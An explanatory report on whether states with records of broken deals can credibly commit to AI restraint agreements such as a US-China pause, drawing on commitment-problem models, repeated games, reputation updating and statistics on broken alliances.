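# Credible commitment in AI restraint agreements between states with a history of broken deals

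## What a commitment problem is and how deals get broken

When governments agree to limit artificial intelligence (AI), each has to believe that the others will keep the agreement, even after the balance of power shifts or a new leader takes office. Political scientists study this as the problem of credible commitment. The problem is much older than AI, and most of the evidence on it comes from wars, alliances and arms control.

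A *restraint agreement* is an agreement between states to limit the development or use of some AI capability. Researchers have drafted several. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China. An executive council would head the coalition, and each of the two countries could check on the other by its own means. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines another proposal, the AI Futures Project's "Plan A". In that plan, the same two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

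Suppose both governments prefer such a pause to a race, because it lowers the risk of catastrophe, saves money and leaves neither behind, and each knows the other sees it this way. They may still not sign, because the pause has to last for years and each can imagine the other dropping it in a later year.

A *commitment* is a pledge to do or not do something in the future, and a *credible commitment* is one that others believe the pledger will keep. Patell and Guest (2026) add in *Demonstrating Restraint* that, for game theorists, this belief must rest on keeping the pledge still being the rational choice when the time comes. To *renege* is to break or abandon a commitment, openly or in secret.

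### The incentive to renege

A government may doubt a rival's promise for three reasons. It may not know what the rival wants, for instance whether the rival seeks safety or is buying time. It may be unable to see what the rival does. Or it may understand the rival's aims and watch every one of its data centres, but still expect the rival to gain by breaking the deal later. Only the third reason is a *commitment problem* in the strict sense.

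The strict sense of "commitment problem" comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War harms both sides, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states can still fail to reach one. The first is that leaders have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to lie about it. The second is the commitment problem, in which a settlement can fail because at least one side would have an incentive to renege. Here he assumes that neither side has secrets and that their motives never change, so the distrust comes from their situation.

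He illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers living in peace to a gunfight. With no sheriff in town, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings sustain cooperation in many other settings but not here, because whoever gets shot has no next round in which to retaliate.

Fearon's model of preventive war shows the same thing over time. A rising state A and a declining state B divide something of value in every period. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ today and a higher p₂ from the next period on. War costs B an amount c, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight each side puts on the next period relative to this one. A cannot bind itself to demand less tomorrow than its new strength will allow. So even if A hands B everything today, B does better to attack at once whenever

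δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

In an invented example, the stake is worth 1 per period and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so holding all of it forever is worth 10. A's chance of winning a war is 50 percent now and 80 percent later, and war costs B 1. If B fights now, it expects half of 10, minus 1, which is 4. If it keeps the peace, it gets at most 1 today and a tenth of the stake in each later period, which is worth 1.9 in total. B therefore attacks, even though both sides know all these numbers and would have preferred a permanent even split.

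Fearon's historical case is Russia before 1914. Russian leaders, fearing an Austrian and German attack, might have wished to promise not to press too hard in the Balkans. The promise would have been worthless because, even without the difficulty of monitoring it, a stronger Russia could have pressed harder openly and Austria would have had to accept it.

That is why *verification*, the means by which one party checks that another is complying, does less than people often hope. It addresses unseen conduct directly, but it reduces the incentive to renege only through whatever follows detection. Ikle (1960), writing at RAND, an American research institute, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection does not deter a violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. The next year he asked what comes after detection, and Roberts returned to the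 question decades later in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*. The gap remains in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, which ends its analysis at detection and leaves the response unspecified.

In Gan's model, monitoring holds a pause together because a government that discovers its rival's secret advance early enough can restart its own development and recover its position, and the rival knows this. If there is no time to recover, the same inspections and evidence deter nobody.

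Even a state that knows its rival's motives today may not be able to predict how the rival will act later. Patell and Guest distinguish two difficulties. In a *power shift*, a state becomes far stronger, and its earlier behavior may be a poor guide to what it will do then. In a *type shift*, the state's disposition changes because new people take office or the current ones change their minds. Either shift could lead a state to break a promise its president made sincerely.

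### Three kinds of broken deal

Past deals have failed in different ways, and they do not all teach a rival the same lesson.

- **Open exit.** The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with Russia in 2002.
- **Secret cheating.** The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and kept a hidden weapons programme.
- **Harm to a party that complied or was negotiating.** NATO bombed Libya in 2011, years after it had given up its nuclear programme, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran in June 2025 in the middle of nuclear talks.

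When a state openly withdraws from an agreement, other states have less reason to trust its promise to stay in another. The state may have been truthful throughout, so they need not doubt its declarations, but they doubt how long it will remain committed. Longer notice periods, or laws that slow withdrawal, address that doubt.

When a state cheats secretly, it undermines its promise to be honest. The cheated party then has trouble telling the state's true declarations from false ones, so it either asks for more intrusive inspection or stops asking for inspection altogether.

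The third kind damages an *assurance*, a promise not to harm or exploit a state if it complies. This kind matters most to the party that must give something up first. Better inspection does not repair the damage and may make things worse, since it shows a possible attacker what the state has and where. A government that has always stayed in its treaties and reported truthfully could still break this promise.

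Writers on AI use "restraint" for two different promises. One is a promise to cap AI development. Patell and Guest use the word for the other, a decision by the United States not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if powerful AI made that easy. This report calls that an assurance. A state could keep either promise while breaking the other, for example by respecting a cap and still attacking its partner.

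### Why "broken" is often in dispute

Lawyers would object to grouping these cases together. Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, defines *withdrawal* as a unilateral act by which a state ends its membership of a treaty. If the treaty has only two parties, withdrawal ends it for both. A state that follows the treaty's own exit rules does not break the treaty by leaving. If it ignores those rules, it remains a party and may be in breach once it stops performing. A state that leaves is still responsible for violations that came before its exit took effect, as Helfer (2010) notes in *Exiting Custom*.

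A treaty can also *lapse* because its term runs out, because the parties have done all it required, or because it falls out of use. The first American-Soviet limit on offensive missiles, a five-year agreement signed in 1972, expired in 1977, though both sides said they would keep observing it. A *violation* is a failure to meet an obligation that is still binding. Political pledges are not legally binding. The US government regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as such a pledge, so in its view leaving the deal in 2018 violated no treaty, but Iran's leaders called it a breach.

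Even the right to leave can be unclear. Article 56 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party withdraw from a treaty with no exit clause only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the party must give twelve months' notice. When North Korea tried in 1997 to leave a human rights covenant with no such clause, the UN Human Rights Committee and the Secretary-General both rejected the attempt, on different legal grounds. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock, who was preparing the convention's rules, proposed that disarmament treaties should bind indefinitely if they do not mention exit. The drafters disagreed over how he had classified treaties, and Article 56 was the compromise. An AI treaty without an exit clause would probably raise the same dispute over whether parties may leave.

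Rivals do not always care about these categories. The ABM Treaty allowed withdrawal, yet Fearon writes that the American exit and Russian worries about missile defence appear to have contributed to Russia's work on weapons that such defences cannot stop, including a nuclear-powered torpedo (chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). Schmidt finds more generally that members of a treaty ratify fewer later agreements with a state that has left it, though their reactions vary a good deal. The injured party can also be impatient with legal questions. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator who had advised on American-Soviet arms talks, complained that the debate over Soviet violations had become "legalistic trivia" and missed the real issue, the state of American forces.

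A violation is hardest to establish when a state is attacked after complying with an agreement, because the text may not include a promise not to attack it. The state that disarmed believes the two sides had an understanding, but the attacker can reply, sometimes correctly, that it never agreed to one.

### Why AI looks like a hard case

A deal worth keeping when it is signed can become worth breaking even if no one's intentions change. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a state that starts cheating in the second year can reach the frozen frontier faster than if it had started in the first. Gan estimates this effect, cautioning that the figures describe a scenario and rest on assumed national payoffs. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader when the pause starts, but only 5.74 months two years in. Cooperation stops being sustainable after 18.9 months,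 or 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved, while the pause in Plan A is meant to last five years. The exact dates deserve little weight, but the growing incentive to cheat is harder to avoid as long as chips and data centres keep accumulating.

In the United States, private companies build the leading AI systems, so the government has to make promises on behalf of firms it only partly controls. Patell and Guest point out that foreign governments may not believe these companies are separate from the state. They cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

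*Dual use*, where one technology serves both civilian and military ends, makes it hard to check compliance without exposing secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian systems look nearly identical and are used throughout the economy, so inspectors would need access to code, data and deployment plans that no rival wants to show. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, could visit a power plant and learn little about a country's tanks and aircraft. AI is also hard to count, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and estimates of what it can do are frequently wrong. Vaynman and Volpe overstate the case when they treat the risk of exposure as decisive for AI models in general. Under Plan A, inspectors count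 chips and audit data centres, which should expose less than reading a model's code, though it also reveals less about what the chips are doing.

The most disputed reason is the prospect of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and stay ahead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how proponents of this idea expect such a lead to arise. Advanced AI would give the leader new weapons and cyberattacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation, and the leader would then hold or widen its lead. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be enough. If this were true, an AI pause would resemble the gunslingers' truce, because a state that broke it would face no later punishment and would lose little from a bad reputation.

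Fearon (2025) does not believe this, at least where the rival has well-hidden nuclear weapons. To disarm the rival, an attacker would have to find its submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at once, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. A perfect missile shield would only encourage the rival to smuggle its bombs in. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that an AI able to overwhelm today's rivals might not overwhelm a rival that was only slightly behind.

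*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) counters that nuclear forces change slowly. Construction of the first submarine in America's new class began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and AI might uncover weaknesses faster than anyone could repair them. Rendall and colleagues also reply to Fearon's doubts about superintelligence that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. Fearon is persuasive about nuclear forces that have time to adapt, but less so about how much time they would have. His argument also offers little reassurance to states without nuclear weapons.

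A restraint agreement could fail over this even if he is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the same collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe the technology can do, whether or not they are correct, and a government that expects to be overpowered will not wait for the theoretical dispute to be settled. But doubt can also help a deal. Patell and Guest note that an adversary may be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States would get it, and whether it would use it to attack, in which case a fairly modest assurance might be enough to keep the adversary from striking first.

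## What formal models say about promises after a defection

Game theorists use a *repeated game* to study promises that no court enforces. In this kind of game, two players face the same choice repeatedly and can respond to each other's past choices. Here the players are two states, and each year, each state either holds back on AI or races. The payoffs are invented for illustration. If both hold back, each gets 3 a year. If both race, each gets 1. If one *defects*, racing while the other keeps the deal, it gets 5 that year and its partner gets 0.

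If they played only once, both would race, because racing pays more whatever the other does. Repetition changes this because the victim can respond. Suppose each state holds back until the other races, and from then on races for ever. As before, δ is the discount factor. Keeping the deal for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 5 now and 1 in every later year, so restraint is at least as good when

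3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. Even a selfish government has no reason to break the deal if it values next year at least half as much as this year.

Cheating in secret delays the punishment. If a breach goes unnoticed for n years, the defector collects 5 each year and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, the deal holds if the breach goes unnoticed for six years, but not for seven.

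The punishment doesn't have to last forever either. At the same discount factor, the defector loses slightly less from one year of racing than it gained by defecting, but clearly more from two. The states could then return to the deal. But racing also hurts the injured state, so once the breach is over, both would do better to skip the punishment and return to the deal right away, with a payoff of 3 each. The threat deters the defector less if it expects to persuade the injured state to do this.

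Passing the test makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to race, both will race forever, even with a discount factor of 0.99, because neither gains by stopping alone. After a defection, the payoffs alone do not determine whether the states return to the deal or keep racing. Patience can also delay a deal, because the longer its terms will bind, the more each side gains by holding out for better ones.

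### When breaking the deal brings a lasting lead

The victim in this game can punish a defection only by racing as well, and a big enough lead would make that useless. Suppose a defection has a probability q of giving the defector a lasting lead worth 10 a year, starting the next year. If it fails, both states race and get 1 a year each, as before. At a discount factor of 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 30. Defection is worth 5 now plus 9 × [10q + (1 − q)] later, because 1 a year from next year on is worth 9 today. That comes to 14 + 81q, so defection is worth more than restraint once q passes 16/81, or about 20 percent.

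More patient governments are hardly more likely to show restraint. In general, restraint now requires δ ≥ 2/(4 − 9q), and once q exceeds about 22 percent, no discount factor below 1 satisfies this condition. Above that level, the average year after a defection is better than a year under the deal, so the more a government cares about the future, the more it gains by defecting.

The result depends heavily on how long the lead lasts. If it lasted three years before both states went back to racing for a payoff of 1, the chance of success needed to make defection worthwhile would rise from 20 to about 73 percent. With a two-year lead, defection would not be worthwhile even if it were sure to succeed. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon doubts that AI would let one nuclear power overwhelm another. His doubt therefore bears directly on whether a deal can hold. Patell and Guest note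 that rivals may expect an American advantage to be temporary, in which case a promise only has to last until they catch up.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Two states share a benefit worth 1 in every period, with a total present value of B. Either could use force to lock in a share for itself (M₁ for state 1, M₂ for state 2), though force destroys part of the total. Suppose state 1 is weak now (at time t) but will be stronger in the next period.

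To stop state 2 from attacking while it has the chance, state 1 must offer it at least M₂(t). As in Fearon's model, it can give up everything now but will later insist on whatever it could then take by force, so the most it can offer is 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If state 2 can get more by fighting, it fights. Rearranging the terms gives

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side measures the growth of state 1's power in one period. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is what remains after each state receives as much as it could take by force. When power shifts by more than the surplus, no believable offer is large enough.

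In Powell's version of the preventive war model, bargaining between very patient states breaks down when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in state 1's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points causes a breakdown, but if it would destroy half or more, no rise is large enough. An AI system that could disarm a nuclear rival would therefore make a breakdown more likely in two ways, by raising one side's chance of winning and by reducing the destruction expected from war.

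The speed of a shift in power also matters, because the surplus only has to cover the shift in a single period. Two states may avoid war during a large shift if it happens gradually and they bargain again at each step, even if the same shift would have led to war had it happened all at once.

Powell finds the same mechanism in two other situations. One is a first-strike advantage, where a state that negotiates instead of attacking shifts power towards its rival by giving it the chance to strike first. The other is bargaining over something that is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Fearon had shown that states in such a dispute need not fight as long as each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly. They may fight when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes it abruptly.

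AI agreements would often be of this last kind, because a state that gives up chips or opens its laboratories also weakens its position in the next negotiation. By Powell's reasoning, a treaty that phased in such concessions would be safer than one that required them all at once.

He also describes how peace can fail without a shift in power. A state that must pay for deterrence every year may decide that removing the threat is cheaper. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, when he wrote that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. An AI pause could fail in the same way if it needed expensive monitoring and a large standby programme in every country.

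### Models of nonproliferation deals

The closest relatives of an AI pause in this literature are deals in which one state agrees not to build nuclear weapons. Here the power shift is a choice. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, start from a state that decides whether to invest in new weapons while a rival watches for signs of it. The investment is not worth making if

δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k,

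where w(1) and w(0) are what the state could expect from a war with and without the weapons, and k is what they cost.

If the weapons are worth more than that, the outcome depends on whether the rival can see the state's investments in them. If it sees every investment, its threat of a preventive war deters the state from building and keeps the peace. If it may miss one, the state is tempted to arm secretly and present the result as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this and may attack on ambiguous evidence. The more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely it is to hit a state that was not arming.

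A state with a record of secret cheating can remain in danger long after it stops. Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their example. Iraq had run secret weapons programmes in the past but had no active nuclear programme when the United States invaded.

Sarah Kreps makes a related argument about AI in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous years before very powerful systems arrive, when states may misjudge each other's progress, and concludes that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Debs and Monteiro's model supports the part about transparency, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, show that inspection can also expose a state's weaknesses. The part about speed is harder to accept, because fast shifts in power break deals in Powell's model.

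Spaniel (2019) asks whether a declining state can make a lasting bargain in which it offers concessions and a rising state does not build nuclear weapons. If a preventive war is a credible threat, or if the weapons cost too much, the rising state does not build them and no concessions are needed. Otherwise, the declining state offers concessions equal to the value of the nuclear programme, and the rising state accepts at once. The declining state keeps making concessions because the rising state would start building if they stopped.

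This works only while the rising state can still build. If an inspector dismantles the programme so thoroughly that restarting it would take decades, the other side has less reason to keep paying. Gan's model of an AI pause relies on a similar threat, that the other side could restart in time. Both models count against designs that require one party to give up its ability to respond before the other has delivered anything.

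Bas and Coe, in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), find that a deal over a nuclear programme is possible only if the alternative is costly conflict, and that states tend to reach one either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous to the state that gives up its programme, and it has to punish cheating with immediate conflict rather than sanctions. A state that expects a generous offer later turns down a modest one now and keeps building. Bas and Coe found support for these predictions in the history of such deals.

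If AI works the same way, a country that is behind would have reason to reject an early cap and bargain again when it has nearly caught up. That would be bad for everyone, because a late deal depends on a threat of war being believable at the worst possible moment. Promising never to improve the offer would help, but that promise has a commitment problem too.

In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), when there is no deal, the state trying to stop the programme watches it and attacks only when the weapon seems imminent. Much of the rest depends on chance, including when the programme advances and when the watching state finds out. Better monitoring can encourage a programme, because a state that trusts its intelligence can wait before attacking, which gives the builder more time.

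### What a rival can infer from a breach

In most of these models, a state keeps its word when doing so is in its interest, and its past record has almost no effect. Governments also try to judge what kind of partner they have. Formal models treat this kind of reputation as an estimate of a state's hidden *type*, which observers revise based on its actions.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a state is reliable. A reliable state breaks a given promise 10 percent of the time and an unreliable one 60 percent of the time. These numbers are also invented. The state then breaks a promise. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is the chance of a breach by a reliable state divided by the total chance of a breach:

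(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.07 / 0.25 = 28 percent.

Suppose instead that the breach happened under pressure so strong that half of all reliable states would also have broken the promise. The same calculation gives 0.35/0.53, or about 66 percent, so the rival has learned very little from the breach. This gives a leader with an excuse good reason to explain it, and the rival good reason to ask whether the pressure was real.

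| What the rival has seen | Chance that the state is reliable |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 70% |
| One ordinary breach | 28% |
| One breach under pressure that would make half of reliable states break | 66% |
| The same, if the pressure also makes 90% of unreliable states break | 56% |
| One ordinary breach, then two kept promises | 66% |
| One ordinary breach, then three kept promises | 82% |

The last two rows suggest that states can repair a reputation fairly quickly, but this depends on assuming that an unreliable state would have had a 60 percent chance of breaking each later promise. If the promises were easy to keep, both types would have kept them and the rival should not change its mind. A clean record would also be worthless as evidence if the state were patient and aggressive, since, as Patell and Guest point out, such a state could feign restraint until it has a decisive advantage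 and only then renege. *Hedging for Better Bets* offers a partial remedy from signalling theory, in which a worried state adopts limited containment, which makes faking cooperation less rewarding for a rising power.

Whether 28 percent is too little trust depends on how much a state would lose if betrayed. In the earlier yearly game, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no lasting lead for the deciding state, that state can race from the start or try restraint with a partner that may be unreliable. An unreliable partner defects in the first year. If the betrayed state can then race for a payoff of 1 a year, restraint is worth trying when the partner has at least a 6 percent chance of being reliable. The required chance rises to 38 percent if the betrayed state gets nothing in every later year, and to 86 percent if it loses 10 in every later year.

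A partner's past conduct changes the decision only when betrayal would do moderate damage. If the damage would be small, a government should sign even with a partner that has just broken a deal. In the most damaging case, it should refuse even a partner with no breaches, because 70 percent confidence in that partner is not enough. Reducing the damage from betrayal may therefore do more for an AI agreement than years spent rebuilding trust.

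Learning more about a rival can make agreement harder. Powell uses the 1930s to criticise models in which states would never fight if they knew everything about each other. Britain made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, but as it learned more, it became surer that it would rather fight than satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's aims in the East that he did not "see any way of accommodating him."

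### New leaders

All these estimates assume that a state has one fixed type. If a new leader can change that type, a rival has to decide how much of the old record still applies.

Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith, in *Trust and Cooperation through Agent-Specific Punishments* (2000), modelled states that punish leaders rather than countries. These states refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated, but resume cooperation once someone else takes office. Citizens can therefore recover the benefits of cooperation by removing the cheat. Leaders who are easy to remove are more careful to keep their word, which makes their promises more credible.

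Few rivals would disregard a country's record entirely when its leader changes, because the new leader inherits the same institutions and interests, and often the same party. Suppose a rival gives half its weight to the country's record and half to the 70 percent it would assume about an unknown state. A change of leader would then help a country with a bad record, raising the rival's estimate from 28 to 49 percent after the ordinary breach, but hurt a country with a good one, lowering an estimate of 90 percent to 80.

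The risk that a new leader will drop the deal also weakens every long promise, including those of reliable leaders, because each government has less to lose by defecting from a deal that may not survive anyway. In the game with a lasting lead, restraint was better than defection as long as the chance of gaining that lead stayed below about 20 percent. That threshold falls to about 12 percent if there is a 5 percent chance each year, or almost one in five over four years, that a new leader on either side openly drops the deal, after which both race. It falls to 8 percent if the yearly risk is 10 percent.

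The credibility of a promise depends on how much the leader's possible successors disagree about it. Bell et al. (2023) argue that a domestic political consensus gave long-term credibility to US deals against nuclear proliferation. Elections did not threaten the policy because both parties wanted it. An AI agreement that only one party supported would lack this protection, even if the president signed it sincerely.

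McGillivray and Smith's mechanism may also be weaker for AI than for trade. Voters punish a leader for breaking a trade deal because they lose from it, but Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit, as it would from a lasting lead in AI. Chinese citizens cannot vote a leader out, so a rival can expect more continuity from China but has less reason to think that its leader would lose his job over a breach.

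Domestic politics can also make a leader refuse a deal that would be good for the country. In another of Powell's models, a faction in power fights because winning would improve its chances of staying in power. Its opponents would compensate it for keeping the peace, but they cannot commit to sharing power after they take over. A president or party secretary whose hold on office depends on having a foreign rival might refuse an AI pause for the same reason.

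### When a breach in one field affects another

George Downs and Michael Jones argued in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002) that states have several reputations, which may be confined to a subject, a treaty or a partner. The United States and China, for example, have made promises to each other about trade, climate, cyberattacks and other subjects. On this view, if either broke a trade deal, its AI promises would not necessarily lose as much credibility as its trade promises.

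One argument holds that complying with an agreement becomes more or less burdensome over time, and that a state breaks the agreement when the burden gets too great. Other states should then lower their trust only in agreements that could become burdensome for similar reasons and that the state values no more than the one it broke. A government that drops a tariff agreement to protect its steelworkers has shown that it gives in to steelworkers, which is weak evidence about whether it would secretly train a banned AI system.

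The earlier calculation can account for the kind of deal a state broke. Suppose states that would be reliable on AI break trade deals 30 percent of the time, and unreliable ones break them 35 percent of the time. A broken trade deal then lowers the estimated probability that a state is reliable on AI only from 70 to 67 percent. A breach of an arms agreement should lower it much more, because a state would be tempted to break either an arms or an AI agreement to gain a military advantage over the same rival.

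Whether a state keeps its promises may also depend on the partner. A state that breaks a promise to a weak country, knowing that the country cannot respond, has not shown that it would break one to a nuclear power. This offers some reassurance to China and the United States, but not to smaller countries that would be asked to give something up under an AI agreement.

Downs and Jones's argument is persuasive when the cause of a breach is specific to one field, but less so when the cause is general. A president who dislikes binding agreements, or a legal system that lets each new president withdraw from them unilaterally, affects trade, arms control and AI alike, so rivals would be right to generalise from breaches of that kind. The two kinds of breach are hard to tell apart because a government that has just broken a deal will probably describe the reason as exceptional in either case.

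### Where the payoffs come from

None of the payoffs in these examples came from evidence, and changing them can change the results. In the original game, mutual racing had a payoff of 1 a year. A government that fears a catastrophe might put it at −5. It would then keep the deal if its discount factor were at least 0.2, rather than 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would gamble on a lasting lead only if the chance of getting one exceeded 52 percent, rather than 20 percent. Two governments using the same model could therefore reach opposite decisions about whether to cheat because they disagree about how dangerous the race is.

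Analysts can use a model to work out which conditions would hold a deal together and to find errors in reasoning, such as the idea that patience or a clean record is always enough. They cannot use it to learn what leaders in Washington or Beijing think a lead would be worth, or what those leaders conclude from each other's broken promises. The leaders' statements are poor evidence, because a government that intends to break a deal has a strong incentive to sound committed to it.

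## What the statistics on broken alliances and debts show

Governments' actions after another state broke a deal are better evidence than their statements about it. Political scientists have studied two centuries of alliances and government debts to see what happened to states that broke their word. Much of this work responds to sceptics who doubt that past conduct matters much.

### The sceptics' case

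In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer studied crises among the European powers before the First World War. He argued that people attribute conduct they dislike to the other side's character and conduct they welcome to its circumstances, so when a rival backs down, its opponent credits the circumstances and still expects a fight next time.

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined how leaders assessed their opponents in the 1930s and in the crises over Berlin and Cuba. He concluded that they judged a threat by the power and interests behind it at the time, and paid little attention to whether the other side had carried out earlier threats. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western officials took him more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew. Huth and Russett reached a similar result in a statistical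 study of 54 attempts to deter an attack on another country, in which past behaviour had no effect (cited in Kimball and Alatassi, *Previous commitments & future promises*, 2009).

These studies are about threats, though, and an AI agreement depends on promises. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* replies to the sceptics that a narrow focus on coercive threats misses other settings, such as alliances, where a state's record does count.

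Crises are also a biased sample. If a state has a reputation for standing firm, most opponents leave it alone, and the few that challenge it have some special reason to think it will yield. Its reputation then seems to make little difference in the crises that do occur, even though it prevented many others. *The Costs of Reneging* (Gibler 2008) studies alliances instead of crises partly to avoid this problem.

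If the habit Mercer describes also governs promises between rivals, a state would blame an unwelcome breach on its rival's character but explain welcome compliance by saying the rival had no choice. Bad records would then stick, good ones would hardly form, and the earlier calculation in which three kept promises more than made up for one breach would be too optimistic.

### How often alliances fail, and when

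States usually keep their alliance commitments. Kimball and Alatassi report a finding by Leeds, Long and Mitchell that allies did what they had promised in 74.5 percent of the cases where events called on them to act. This figure probably understates how reliable allies are, because attackers tend to pick victims whose allies look weak or unreliable. Bad alliances are therefore tested in war more often than good ones.

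States usually break alliances in peacetime. In the period that Kimball and Alatassi studied, states broke 66 alliances, only 15 of them during a war. The same paper summarises Leeds and Savun's study of two-member alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. A change in a member's military power raised the rate of opportunistic breaches by 152 percent, a new alliance with an outsider raised it by 128 percent, and a change in a member's political institutions raised it by 77 percent. The largest effect, that of a change in military power, is consistent with Fearon's and Powell's models.

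Leeds, Mattes and Vogel studied how changes of leader affected two-member alliances between 1919 and 2001. In countries that were not democracies, a violation was nearly four times as likely after power passed to a leader with a different base of support. In democracies, they found no such effect, even when the governing party changed. Taken at face value, this means a succession in Beijing would put an AI agreement at greater risk than an election in Washington would.

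Democracies can abandon agreements when power changes hands. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, after the presidency changed parties. Democracies may also look reliable because they promise less. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, in *Careful Commitments*, analysed alliance treaties from 1815 to 2003 and found that democracies allied with each other were more likely to promise consultation instead of committing in advance to fight. They argue that democratic leaders expect serious consequences for breaking an agreement, and so design ones they can probably keep. A cap on frontier AI would be much harder to keep than a promise to consult.

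### Whether violators find new partners

Gibler found that pairs of states were less likely to form an alliance if a current leader had broken one before, and that a leader's record also affected the country's military disputes. In *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* (2012), Mark Crescenzi and three colleagues tracked the state's record instead of the leader's and gave violations less weight as they aged. Using alliance data from 1816 to 2000, they found that states with a reputation for keeping agreements were significantly more likely to join new alliances.

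Kimball and Alatassi disagreed, concluding that other states generally forgive violators, especially weak ones. They took 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950 and checked whether each later formed another. Of the 18 states that had violated an alliance, 17 did (94 percent), compared with 31 of the 42 states with clean records (74 percent).

The paper's own list of countries suggests a different explanation. Fourteen of the 18 violators were European, and the Cold War gave nearly every European government a reason to join a bloc, whatever its record. All 11 of the states that had broken no alliance and formed no new one were in Latin America or the Caribbean, where a common defence treaty had existed since 1947, so they had less need of another. The list also classes the United States in 1947 as a lesser power, which makes the conclusion about weak states hard to trust. Still, 17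 of the 18 violators formed new alliances, which is enough to show that a breach does not permanently exclude a state from them.

*How International Reputation Matters* (LeVeck and Narang 2017) offers a way to reconcile these findings. Like the earlier calculation about a breach under pressure, it gives less weight to violations in "harder times", when many states were breaking alliances, and more to violations in "easier times". Hungary, Poland, Romania and three other communist states each have one violation in 1949, when Soviet-bloc states renounced their treaties with Yugoslavia. A government looking for an ally could learn little about Hungary from that violation. It could learn more about Malta from the alliance Malta broke in 1987, when hardly any other state was breaking one.

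LeVeck and Narang then estimated each state's chance of gaining an alliance in a given year, using 4,794 observations, each covering one state in one year. A simple count of past violations had a weak effect. Each violation lowered the odds by about 10 percent in the most basic version of the model and by 4 percent in the fullest, where the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The score that took account of context had an effect distinguishable from chance in every version of this main model. The online appendix to *How International Reputation Matters* lists the scores, and the last column below converts them into approximate odds using the appendix's rounded estimate of 1 percent per point.

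| State and year of latest violation | Violations so far | Score | Lower odds of a new alliance than with a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, 1960 | 1 | 6 | 6% |
| Hungary, 1949 | 1 | 9 | 9% |
| United States, 1980 | 1 | 11 | 10% |
| Soviet Union, 1945 | 5 | 59 | 45% |
| United Kingdom, 1975 | 1 | 68 | 49% |
| Malta, 1987 | 1 | 81 | 56% |
| France, 1966 | 4 | 113 | 68% |

A single British violation in a calm period counted more heavily than five Soviet ones, most of them around the Second World War. But power mattered more than any record. In the same model, a major power's odds of gaining an alliance were about four times those of an otherwise similar state. On these figures, France, even after four violations, was slightly more likely to gain an alliance than a lesser power that had never broken its word. The sceptics were right that present power matters more than past conduct,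 but they went too far if they meant that past conduct hardly matters.

The penalty also fades slowly. After one violation, a state's chance of gaining an alliance dropped immediately, then recovered over about 15 years. The pause in Plan A is meant to last five years, so if AI agreements followed the same pattern, a government that broke a major deal shortly before signing would still be under suspicion when the pause ended.

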